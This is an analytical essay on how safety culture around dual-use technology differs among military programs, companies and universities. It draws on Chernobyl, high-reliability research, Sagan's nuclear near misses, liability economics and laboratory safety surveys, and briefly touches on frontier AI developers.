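# Safety culture around dual-use technology in militaries, firms and universities

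## What is being compared, and how safety culture can be measured

Dual-use technology is knowledge, material or equipment that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Export-control law uses the term more narrowly. In the European Union, it covers items with both civil and military uses, including software and technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. The wider sense also covers technology that terrorists or careless researchers could use to cause serious harm without any military involvement.

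Vaccine researchers have to grow the anthrax bacterium, which an attacker could spread. A nuclear reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, the explosive material in many atomic bombs. Chemical plants make plastics with phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of "dual-use foundation models" from a US executive order, since revoked. The definition covered AI models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier to design a biological weapon or mount a powerful cyberattack.

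Armed forces, companies and universities all handle dual-use technology, and all have had accidents with it. People who study those accidents often trace them to safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities that decide how much weight safety gets against an organization's other goals. People have long argued about whether one type of institution has a better safety culture than another, with more confidence than the evidence supports.

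### Three types of institution

A military program is research or an operation run by armed forces or on their behalf. Orders come down a chain of command, and a commander can halt the work at once. People report accidents up the same chain, and if the work is secret, the reports may go no further. Money comes from the defense budget, so the program does not depend on sales. Some military units are the standard examples of high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

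In military programs, officers commonly move to a new post every few years, while civilian employees tend to stay longer. In January 2024, federal workers had been with their employer for a median of 6.5 years, compared with 3.5 years for private-sector workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025). Such differences are partly due to older workforces, and the federal figure covers every agency, so it is only a rough guide to tenure at a weapons laboratory.

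A firm is a for-profit company that develops, makes or sells the technology, and its executives command on behalf of the owners. Customers and investors pay for the work, so delay costs money, and most employees can work out how much. Executives can stop the work, and so can a regulator where the law requires a license, as it does for nuclear power. The duty to report an accident depends on the industry. The operator of a nuclear plant must report a long list of events to its regulator, while the maker of ordinary business software has far fewer such duties.

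A principal investigator runs each university laboratory. This is a professor who wins grants from outside sponsors and spends them on equipment, staff and often students' pay. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of academic chemistry in the United States, likens these research groups to fiefdoms. The head of department is responsible for safety but is often a principal investigator too, with the same deadlines as everyone else. Some professors regard outside inspections as an obstacle to research and a breach of academic freedom. The students who do much of the bench work depend on the professor for money and for their degree, and they leave when they get it. One of them told the committee that "time is thesis." These students have good reason to keep quiet about a spill. The council acknowledged that it relied partly on experience and anecdote, and chemists may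 differ from biologists or computer scientists, but the incentives it describes exist wherever grants pay for students.

In US pathogen research, one outside body, the Federal Select Agent Program, has power over military, company and university laboratories. The health and agriculture departments run it jointly, and it regulates select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. (A laboratory's biosafety level, or BSL, is a separate measure that grades its containment from 1, the least strict, to 4.) Every registered laboratory must immediately report a theft, loss or release to the program, which can suspend or revoke a registration. For further investigation of a federal laboratory, the program can refer the case to another federal inspector general, which keeps the matter inside the government.

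Many institutions do not fit neatly into any of the three types. Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, is a hybrid institution, meaning one that mixes the types. The federal government owns it, but the University of California managed it for six decades, and companies in which the university is a partner have managed it since 2006. Its purpose makes it a military program, though many of its scientists have spent their careers in academic life.

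Civilian government laboratories, such as those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), are funded by taxpayers and run by officials but have no military mission. Most datasets group them with military laboratories. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program classed 36% of its 230 registered entities as academic, 17% as commercial and 13% as federal government. The federal category does not separate Army institutes from the CDC. A gap between "federal" and "academic" laboratories is therefore weak evidence about armed forces.

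There is also little agreement on how well government laboratories do on safety. The National Research Council noted a continuing debate over whether the national laboratories are far ahead of universities. It praised the precautions at one of them, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, based on a visit, but that laboratory is civilian, and a single visit is weak evidence for any general claim.

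### Where the idea of safety culture came from

The term "safety culture" dates from the inquiries after Chernobyl, the nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, during a test of its electrical supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting in late August, and its advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report attributed the disaster to human errors and broken rules, made worse by features of the reactor. The group concluded that properly reviewed procedures were essential but that plants also needed to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture," a phrase it did not define.

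Five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, get "the attention warranted by their significance." The current IAEA glossary keeps almost all of this but replaces "nuclear plant safety" with "protection and safety," so the definition now applies well beyond power stations.

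Strictly, INSAG's wording defines only a good safety culture. By that definition, a plant whose managers always put the schedule first would have no safety culture at all, even if everyone there shared clear habits and priorities. The neutral sense works better for comparing institutions because it allows the culture to be bad. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here," and says that no universal definition exists.

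INSAG recognized that attitudes are hard to observe and proposed judging them by tangible signs, such as whether the unit that checks safety reports to senior management and whether staff have enough time and money to work without haste. It expected most organizations to respond to such questions with "But this is what we do already," so it added a long set of questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist. In later guidance, the IAEA acknowledged that even comprehensive checks of equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture was.

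Researchers measure safety culture in two main ways, both incomplete. The first is a questionnaire, which measures safety climate, meaning what members say about safety at one time. This is a partial gauge of the underlying culture. The second is to count incidents, which caused harm, exposure or loss of containment, and near misses, which could have done so but caused no harm. The National Research Council calls injury counts lagging indicators because they record what has already gone wrong. It found that chemistry laboratories relied mostly on these and urged them to collect leading indicators as well, such as near misses and the results of surprise inspections, which can give warning before anyone gets hurt. However, near-miss counts depend on people volunteering reports.

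### Safety and security

Safety concerns accidents, while security concerns intentional acts such as sabotage or the theft of dangerous material. The IAEA's *Safety and security culture* treats them as separate aims that overlap, since a step taken for one can affect the other. For example, a locked door that keeps out thieves may slow an evacuation, and a rule against discussing a facility's weak points also stops a nearby laboratory from learning about them.

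Safety and security also call for different evidence. Engineers can often estimate the chance of a pump failure from how frequently pumps have failed. The IAEA glossary points out that the likelihood of an attack can't be estimated this way, because it depends on human decisions. A facility with no thefts in thirty years may have excellent guards, or no one may have tried to steal anything. Registers sometimes mix the two subjects. Select agent laboratories, for example, must report thefts, losses and releases. A theft is a crime, a loss is a bookkeeping failure or an undetected crime, and a release is an accident, so a total of all three would be a poor measure of either safety or security.

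### Why raw comparisons mislead

Counts of incidents look like the obvious way to compare institutions, and four things distort them.

Incident counts are hard to compare when the hazards differ. A chemistry department and a BSL-4 laboratory might each record ten incidents in a year. If the chemists had cuts and solvent splashes while the virologists had possible exposures to Ebola, the equal totals would hide the difference in danger. A greater hazard can also lower the count, because people who work with something lethal may take more care and have fewer accidents, even though each one could do far more harm.

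Calculating an incident rate also requires an exposure base, which is the number of people, hours or experiments to divide the incidents by. Good figures are scarce. The Federal Select Agent Program had approved 8,902 people for access to select agents at the end of 2024, but approval is a poor measure of exposure because one approved person may handle anthrax every day and another hardly ever.

Reporting duties also differ. A lab must immediately report a release of a select agent to the program, but has no such duty after an accident with an unlisted microbe. US workplace injury rules cover employees, so the official log can omit injuries to students who are not on the payroll. An institution under strict reporting rules will look worse than one under loose rules, even if their staff are equally careful.

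The last distortion comes from institutions' power to conceal problems. Armed forces can classify an accident, a company can bind its staff to silence, and a professor can make it clear that complaints are unwelcome. Concealment also shaped the report on Chernobyl that introduced the term "safety culture". In 1983, staff at Ignalina, a Soviet plant in Lithuania with the same type of reactor, discovered that inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could at first increase its power. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government's commission had identified some of the design's defects, but the papers that Soviet experts brought to Vienna in August left them out.

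INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, at first relied on what Soviet experts presented and blamed the Chernobyl accident mostly on the operators. It even accused them of breaking a rule against running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power, when no such rule existed. INSAG corrected its account in 1992. It still thought the operators had acted badly, but it now traced the accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants. The ministry responsible for the reactor's design also built the country's nuclear weapons and was used to working in secret.

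These distortions can be large. Suppose two laboratories do the same kind of work with the same pathogens, so the hazard is equal. Laboratory A is large and its staff report nearly every incident, while Laboratory B is small and its staff report one in four.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in a year | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents that happened | 20 | 12 |
| True rate per 100,000 hours | 5 | 12 |
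| Share reported | 90% | 25% |
| Incidents reported | 18 | 3 |
| Reported rate per 100,000 hours | 4.5 | 3 |

Incidents are 2.4 times as frequent at B as at A, but the reported totals alone make A look six times as dangerous as B. Dividing those totals by hours removes the effect of size, yet A's reported rate is still 1.5 times B's.

The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of incidents reported. The safer laboratory therefore looks worse whenever its advantage in reporting is larger than its advantage in safety. Here A's staff are 3.6 times as likely to report an incident (90% against 25%), which outweighs A's 2.4-fold advantage in safety. If a new director at B persuades staff to report 75% of incidents, the count rises from three to nine, and a newspaper would probably call this a crisis even though the laboratory is no more dangerous than before.

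In real data, the second, third and fourth rows of the table are usually missing, and often the first as well. This is less of a problem for severe accidents, because a death or a large explosion is much harder to hide than a needle prick. But there are too few severe accidents to rank institutions precisely.

The comparison matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because firms now lead its development and Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators consider a developer's safety culture before allowing high-risk systems. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology. These include permanent rush and a culture of "no bad news," which also keeps incident counts low.

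## What organization theory predicts for each type

Incident counts alone cannot show which type of institution is safest, so it helps to know what pattern to look for. Sociologists and economists have several explanations of why organizations have accidents. Few of these explanations were meant to compare armed forces, companies and universities, but they have different implications for each.

### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

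The American sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, in which much of a reactor's core melted. He usually explained organizations by who held power in them, but he recalls in *Normal Accidents* (The Montreal Review) deciding that this accident had more to do with how the plant's parts were connected.

Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) rests on two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's note on the book, gives hospitals as an example of both, while many other health care organizations are complex but not tightly coupled.

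Small failures are inevitable in any large system. In a complex one, two of them can combine in a way that no designer foresaw, so the operators misread what is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure spreads before they can work out what is wrong. Managers can't easily solve this by reorganizing. Operators need the freedom to use their own judgment when something unexpected happens, but a tightly coupled system needs central control, because what one operator does immediately affects everyone else. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one adds to the complexity.

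Perrow attributes the existence of such systems to the power of elites, who decide to build them and also have a large say in what anyone learns from an accident. If an inquiry blames the operator, the company can fire the operator and keep the design. CAIDA, an internet research center, quotes a passage in which Perrow warns against assuming that "military superiority and private profits are worth the risks." According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he thought that production pressure usually overrides safety and that accidents are less likely where employees have strong representation. He also thought it helped if elites used the system themselves, as chief executives and members of Congress do when they fly, though very few of them work in pathogen laboratories.

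Perrow's theory predicts that the technology matters more than the type of institution. A reactor is equally complex whether a navy or an electricity company runs it. Institutions do differ in who can refuse to run the reactor and who investigates after an accident, but Perrow gives little reason to trust generals or executives on either point.

The theory is hard to refute because it holds that accidents will happen "sooner or later", with no deadline, so even a plant that runs for forty years without a meltdown is consistent with it. Its founding case, Three Mile Island, is also weak evidence that trying hard to prevent accidents is not enough, because Perrow conceded that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard.

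### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that did dangerous, complex work and almost never failed. They began with air traffic control, Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid in California, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The group later studied nuclear plants too.

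Aircraft carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a ship that loses half its officers every year and almost its whole crew about every forty months. Many of the people on deck are about twenty years old. Standard safety advice favors stable, experienced teams, so one would expect frequent disasters on such a ship.

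The researchers credited several practices. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to stop flights if they see something wrong. Sailors are often publicly congratulated for doing so correctly and are not punished for a mistaken stop. Training is continuous, so nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. Long-serving chief petty officers move between similar ships and carry knowledge that the manuals leave out, while new officers question old routines.

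People also check each other constantly. Before a plane lands, crews must adjust the four engines that control the stopping cables to match the plane's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may be listening as the settings are read back. By April 1987, planes had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that lost an aircraft. The researchers estimated that serious uncorrected errors occurred in about one in a million settings across the fleet.

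That estimate is less reliable than it sounds, because it relies on experienced sailors' recollection that six or seven serious errors had occurred in twenty years, and the Navy did not document errors that were caught in time. The researchers were also guests of the Navy, and they had chosen organizations to study because those organizations were successful. Without a comparison group of organizations that followed the same practices and failed, nobody can say which practices mattered.

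Air traffic controllers keep planes five miles apart, which gives them the slack that Perrow's worst systems lack, so their record is weak evidence about tightly coupled technology. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the high reliability group's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

Later researchers summarized the findings as five habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists them. Members of a high-reliability organization worry about failures they have not yet seen, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations, keep a few people constantly aware of the whole operation, and practice improvising. In an emergency, they defer to expertise over seniority.

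None of these habits is exclusively military, but armed forces have unusual means of keeping them up. In peacetime a navy can spend months rehearsing, which a company can't do because it needs to produce something to sell. This advantage depends on money and time. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the researchers following it saw the risks to its crew rise. They called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it wasn't ready.

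A good record in one unit may also be weak evidence of reliability in its parent organization. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organization. Pacific Gas & Electric, for example, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by one of its power lines. Even a good unit can quickly become less reliable. When the US Navy submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001, crew members whose jobs required them to question their captain had not done so. APSF (2003), an anesthesia safety newsletter, describes a culture that went from high to low reliability within hours.

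### A test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools' predictions about US nuclear weapons operations by looking for near misses in formerly classified archives. He chose a case that should have favored the optimists, because the US military was highly professional and under firm civilian control, and it had every reason to avoid an accidental nuclear war.

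One of the near misses came on October 28, 1962, at the end of the most dangerous stretch of the Cuban missile crisis. Sagan retells it in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book in which he debates Kenneth Waltz. NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, was told that a nuclear-armed missile had left Cuba and was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The report was believable because Soviet missiles in Cuba had caused the crisis. Officers discovered the mistake only after the predicted impact time had passed without an explosion. A radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and the control room mistook it for a real one.

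A tool for testing the warning system fed into the live system and caused a false alarm, though no equipment had broken. This is the kind of unplanned interaction that Perrow described. A missile from Cuba would have arrived so quickly that there was almost no time to sort out the error. Afterward, the military left the relevant procedures as they were.

The military responded no better to two other incidents from the same crisis. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth as previously scheduled, and nobody seems to have considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without outside authorization. Someone then altered the evidence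 to hide this from higher authorities. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, commanders went on alert again and repeated some of the same risky operations.

Sagan also found a safety measure that created a new danger. The Air Force had a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the link to Thule went dead, commanders would not know whether the equipment had failed or an attack had begun, so NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command also wanted its own confirmation and kept a B-52 bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons circling overhead. If the bomber had crashed on the station and a weapon had gone off, the backups would have falsely confirmed a Soviet attack. Planners had not considered this possibility. A B-52 did crash near Thule in 1968, but without a nuclear explosion.

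The optimists thought backup equipment, learning from mistakes and a strong, disciplined culture would keep organizations safe. Sagan concluded that each could backfire. Commanders have good reason to blame the lowest-ranking person involved in a mistake, so people in the field have good reason not to report it. Discipline and isolation create loyalty, which can turn into worry about the unit's reputation and contempt for outsiders. Secrecy then keeps away the people most likely to object. In several of his examples, civilians forced the change, as when they ended the routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers in 1968 after a series of crashes.

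The high-reliability researchers replied, fairly, that they had never promised safety. Rochlin and his colleagues had already accepted in 1987 that the idea of normal accidents was well grounded, and presented their cases as rare exceptions. In his 1994 reply to Sagan's book, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte complained that Sagan had turned a description of some unusual organizations into a general theory of how to prevent accidents.

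A defender of that school can also point out that no accidental war occurred. Sagan attributes this to luck, but the near misses could equally show that the last safeguard worked, and it is hard to tell which from the historical record. The Strategic Air Command was also not much like a carrier deck. Its officers altered evidence, so it lacked the open reporting that the Berkeley group admired, and its failures don't show that open reporting fails. Armed forces also sometimes learn from their failures. Dietterich cites an account of the US Navy adopting high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner.

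Sagan is more convincing on learning, which matters most for comparing institutions. Mistakes on an aircraft carrier happen in front of hundreds of people, but only two people may be present when a missile crew makes one. Military programs should therefore do best at visible, frequently repeated tasks and worst at rare, secret ones.

### Getting used to warnings

Open reporting does not help if people stop regarding warnings as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Kroll and colleagues recount that some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people stopped treating that knowledge as a warning.

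Engineers first found damage to the shuttle's seals that the design did not allow for. They analyzed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the shuttle came back. They then came to expect damage, and compared each new case with the last flight instead of the original standard. Nobody had to break a rule or intend any harm, because each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one.

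Safety standards can slip in any institution, but in different ways. In a firm, or a hybrid like the shuttle program, where a public agency bought its boosters from a company, schedules and contracts make it convenient to judge a risk acceptable. In a university, a new student learns what is normal from the previous student, who may have been cutting corners for years. Frequent rotation in the military might help, since newcomers ask why things are done a certain way, but it may also remove the only people who remember the original standard.

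Another sociologist, Ron Westrum, sorted organizations by how they treat people who bring bad news. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, describes his three-part scale. Pathological organizations revolve around power, and their leaders punish the messenger. Bureaucratic organizations revolve around rules, and their leaders ignore the messenger. Generative organizations revolve around performance, and their leaders want the news and train people to bring it.

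The evidence already contradicts a simple division into bureaucratic armies and generative firms. Within the same armed forces, the carrier deck was generative despite a rigid hierarchy, while the missile base at Malmstrom was closer to pathological. If Westrum is right, cultures should differ more within each type of organization than between types. Westrum himself thought the link between culture and safety needed more research.

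In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols followed two nuclear power facilities for several years and concluded that organizations can drift toward disaster unless they keep enough resources in the right places to learn from unusual events. A company under financial pressure may see those resources as waste.

### What a firm stands to lose

Economists start by asking who pays for an accident. If a firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this incentive weakens when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. A firm worth $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because it can't pay more than it has.

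Suppose precautions cost *x* and reduce the probability of an accident to *p*(*x*). If the accident would do harm *H*, society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*H* is as low as possible. A firm with assets *A*, smaller than *H*, instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. (This assumes that the firm is neutral about risk, must pay for any accident it causes and has no insurance.)

A hypothetical company with $50 million in assets handles a pathogen. An accident would cause $1 billion of harm, and the company can choose among three levels of precaution.

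| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Basic | $0.2 million | 0.5% | $5.2 million | $0.45 million |
| Full | $2 million | 0.1% | $3 million | $2.05 million |

Society would want the company to take full precautions, but the company saves $1.6 million by choosing the basic ones, which make an accident five times as likely. It would take no precautions if its assets were under $40 million, and full precautions only if they were over $450 million.

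The company may also do work it should not do at all. If the project earns $2 million before these costs, the company will go ahead because its own expected cost is only $0.45 million. But the project costs society $3 million even with full precautions.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Under that rule, the company in the example would choose full precautions once its assets passed $360 million. The company with $50 million has little reason to buy full insurance, because 95% of the premium would cover harm that it would never otherwise have to pay for.

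A government can require insurance. This works well if the insurer can observe a firm's precautions, such as a filter or an alarm, and set premiums accordingly. It works badly when precautions are harder to observe, as with staff training, because a fully insured firm may then take less care than an uninsured one. A government can also require a minimum level of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that this may shut out some small firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Other remedies include direct safety regulation, criminal penalties and making a parent company liable for its subsidiary.

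For ordinary accidents, rich firms should be more careful than poor ones. That difference disappears as the possible harm grows, because liability for a pandemic would bankrupt any company. Fear of prison can still restrain executives, as can reputation and professional pride, which Shavell's model leaves out.

Liability is also a weak check on the other types. In the United States, a central Treasury fund pays most court awards against the federal government, so a military program may never pay for an accident it caused. A university with a large endowment may be able to pay damages, but the professor who decides on the precautions usually does not pay them.

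### Universities as loosely coupled organizations

Organization theorists call universities loosely coupled, meaning that their parts respond to one another only weakly. Professors with their own grants are largely independent of the dean, and their students soon leave.

Loose coupling has advantages for a university. A fire in one chemistry laboratory doesn't shut down the physics department, and a researcher can usually postpone an experiment without delaying anyone else. No single commander can impose a bad decision on every laboratory. By Perrow's reasoning, most university accidents should stay small.

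The same independence keeps lessons from spreading. If a student is burned in one laboratory, the professor next door may not hear about it, and there may be nobody with both the authority and the inclination to change the practice in both places. High turnover alone doesn't explain this, since aircraft carriers lose people at least as fast. Carriers have chief petty officers who pass knowledge from one crew to the next, and crews rehearse before they deploy. A university laboratory may have a long-serving manager who passes on knowledge in the same way, but some may have only the last student's notes.

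A hazard can be tightly coupled even when the organization handling it is loosely coupled. A runaway chemical reaction is tightly coupled wherever it happens, and a contagious pathogen can spread beyond the lab of the professor responsible for it. Universities should therefore have many small accidents of the same few kinds, and occasionally a large one if they handle something that can spread.

### Predictions to test

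The theories conflict in places, so the evidence cannot support all of these predictions equally. Every comparison must also account for differences in hazard and reporting.

| Type | Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military program | Crews have few accidents at visible tasks that they rehearse constantly | Lower accident rates than firms or universities doing similar work | Equal or higher rates |
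| Military program | Secret programs repeat failures until outsiders intervene | Inquiries that find hidden or ignored warnings | Prompt and lasting fixes from inside |
| Firm | Precautions increase with what the owners stand to lose | Small, poor firms do worse than rich ones with the same hazard | No difference by wealth |
| Firm | Managers discount warnings when delay is expensive | Known hazards left alone to protect a budget or schedule | Costly shutdowns that managers order without outside pressure |
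| University | Similar accidents recur in separate laboratories, and most stay small | Repeated causes across a campus, with little spread | Lessons that quickly reach every laboratory |
| Hybrid institution | Warnings get lost between the owner and the contractor | Inquiries that find one side knew and the other did not act | Shared reports that lead to joint action |
| All types | The treatment of bad news matters more than the type | Wider gaps within each type than between types | Consistent gaps between types |

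## Surveys and injury statistics

Most of these predictions concern accident rates, and nobody has good figures for research laboratories. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found no regulator, university or professional body that had counted a year's accidents in academic laboratories, so there is no rate to compare with those of firms or military programs. Researchers have instead surveyed laboratory staff about their habits. Commentators have used injury statistics that US employers compile for other purposes, sometimes with bad results.

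### University, government and company laboratories

The broadest comparison comes from a questionnaire that the Center for Laboratory Safety at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran in 2012. Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, which sells safety compliance software, helped distribute it. About 2,400 scientists replied, mostly from the United States and Britain. In *Laboratory safety attitudes and practices* (2016), Imke Schröder and colleagues sorted the American replies by type of employer.

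| | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Used an official risk-assessment form | 18% | 51% (or 36%) | 43% |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

The paper's abstract gives the government figure for risk assessment as 51%, but Ménard and Trant cite the same paper for 36%. The abstract is probably more reliable, since Schröder's team had the data. About a quarter of scientists across all the American replies said they used their organization's form, which is consistent with either figure. The raw data are public as *Lab Safety Survey 2012*, so anyone can recompute the number.

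Universities come last either way. The discrepancy only affects whether government laboratories did better or worse than companies, and both groups are so small that chance alone could easily produce a gap of 12 percentage points. Ménard and Trant also describe this row as the share of people who assessed risk at all, which is too harsh. According to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, more than half of the American scientists said that they assessed risk "informally," so many who filled in no form may still have considered the risks.

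Lab coat use is 21 percentage points higher in companies than in universities, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the samples were random. Government staff fall in between. They are clearly ahead of university staff on eye protection and risk forms, but their lead on lab coats could be due to chance.

The samples were not random, though. The organizers e-mailed scientists who had registered on Nature's website and asked research leaders to pass the questionnaire on. It had almost 100 questions, and people who care about safety may have been more willing to finish it. Some of the gap would also reflect the type of work rather than the employer if the company group contained more chemists, who need goggles more often than many neuroscientists do.

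Training doesn't explain the gap. *Lab safety* (Galitzer, 2015), a summary for staff at Kansas State University, reports that training and perceptions of risk were similar in all three groups. In each group, researchers thought their work was less risky than they believed their employers considered it. About a quarter of researchers had received no training on very hazardous materials or procedures that they used, according to UCLA's press release, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015).

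Enforcement is a more likely explanation. People in university and government laboratories were more likely to follow the rules on protective equipment if they believed their surroundings were dangerous. This suggests that they treated wearing goggles as a matter of personal judgment, whereas company staff wore them because the company required it. The evidence is thin, because the same pattern could easily go undetected among 120 company staff who mostly wore the equipment anyway.

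The law may matter more than the type of employer. Almost two-thirds of the British scientists used their organization's risk-assessment form, which Britain's safety regulator requires, compared with a quarter of the Americans. This gap of about 40 percentage points is wider than the 25-point gap between American companies and universities. Filling in a form doesn't prove that someone works safely, but the comparison suggests that a legal duty can change habits across a whole country, whoever the employer is.

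None of these figures is specific to armed forces, because "government" again includes both civilian and military laboratories, and 133 people would be too few to split between the two.

### Supervisors and accidents

Schröder's team also found large differences among universities' own laboratories. Of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who said their supervisor did not actively support safety, 72% reported having seen or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those who said their supervisor actively checked on safety.

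These percentages are hard to reconcile with the same survey's finding that only 30% of all academic respondents had witnessed at least one major injury, meaning one that needed a medical professional. Junior researchers may have seen more injuries than senior researchers, but probably not enough to explain the discrepancy, so the press release may have left out a condition that defined the two groups. The reported direction of the link is more believable than its reported size.

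Schröder warned that the link was "not necessarily causal." A student who has just seen a colleague burned may well rate the professor poorly, even if the professor could have done nothing. A bad accident can also turn an indifferent supervisor into an active one, which would make the true benefit of supervision larger than it looks. Still, the result fits the prediction that the wide differences are within each type of institution, and a company average would likewise hide bad managers.

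Surveys that question only supervisors may miss safety problems, because supervisors may not know how their own laboratories run. In the full survey, about 40% of junior scientists said that someone worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of senior scientists. Only 12% of the juniors thought safety took precedence over all other priorities in their laboratory, compared with 36% of the seniors. More than a quarter of the juniors had been injured and not reported it to their supervisor.

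*Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent survey, sent to about 150 university laboratory heads and 60 companies, all partners of two research centers. It received 31 replies from universities and 26 from companies. About 90% of the academic respondents had written procedures for potentially hazardous work and about 85% regularly discussed safety in group meetings, but only about half knew of a database of incidents in their department. That last figure supports the prediction that lessons are poorly shared between university laboratories.

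The university and company respondents answered different questions, and most of the companies' questions were open-ended, so the replies cannot be used to rank universities against firms. Ezenwa and colleagues also warn that the people who replied may care more about safety than those who didn't. The results are much more favorable than those from 2012, but asking professors is likely to produce more favorable results than asking their students.

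### What people say and what they do

About 86% of the scientists in the 2012 survey called their laboratories safe places to work, yet just under half had been injured at work. Many of the injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks, so the two answers do not strictly contradict each other. One scientist who had been scratched by a monkey wrote that this was bound to happen in that line of work.

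Ménard and Trant see a culture in which risky habits have become so normal that insiders no longer notice them, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals. They also distrust the survey figures, because scientists know they are supposed to wear goggles and some will report wearing them more often than they do. Observers could check, but Ménard and Trant found no study of academic laboratories that had used them. If company employees feel more pressure to give the approved answer, over-reporting could explain part of companies' lead over universities.

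Ménard and Trant's more basic objection is that nobody had linked survey answers to accidents. They found no research on whether people in academic laboratories who value safety also work more safely, or on how the use of protective equipment relates to the number or severity of accidents. They raise the possibility that protective equipment encourages people to take bigger risks, though this is little reason to think that it does no good. In one study of a training program, students reported better knowledge and attitudes afterward but no safer behavior.

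The Schröder survey gives moderate confidence that American university scientists followed basic precautions less often than company scientists in 2012, but it can't show how many more accidents resulted.

### Naval aviators and hospital staff

Few surveys compare armed forces with other groups. In the best-known one, David Gaba, Sara Singer and colleagues (2003) asked 23 closely matched questions of US naval aviators in 226 squadrons and staff at 15 California hospitals. The researchers counted an answer as problematic if it suggested that a good safety climate was missing, for example if the respondent expected to be punished for a mistake.

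On average, 5.6% of the aviators' answers were problematic, compared with 17.5% of the hospital staff's. In the most hazardous parts of hospitals, such as operating rooms and emergency departments, the figure was 20.9%. On some questions, hospital staff gave problematic answers up to 12 times as often as aviators.

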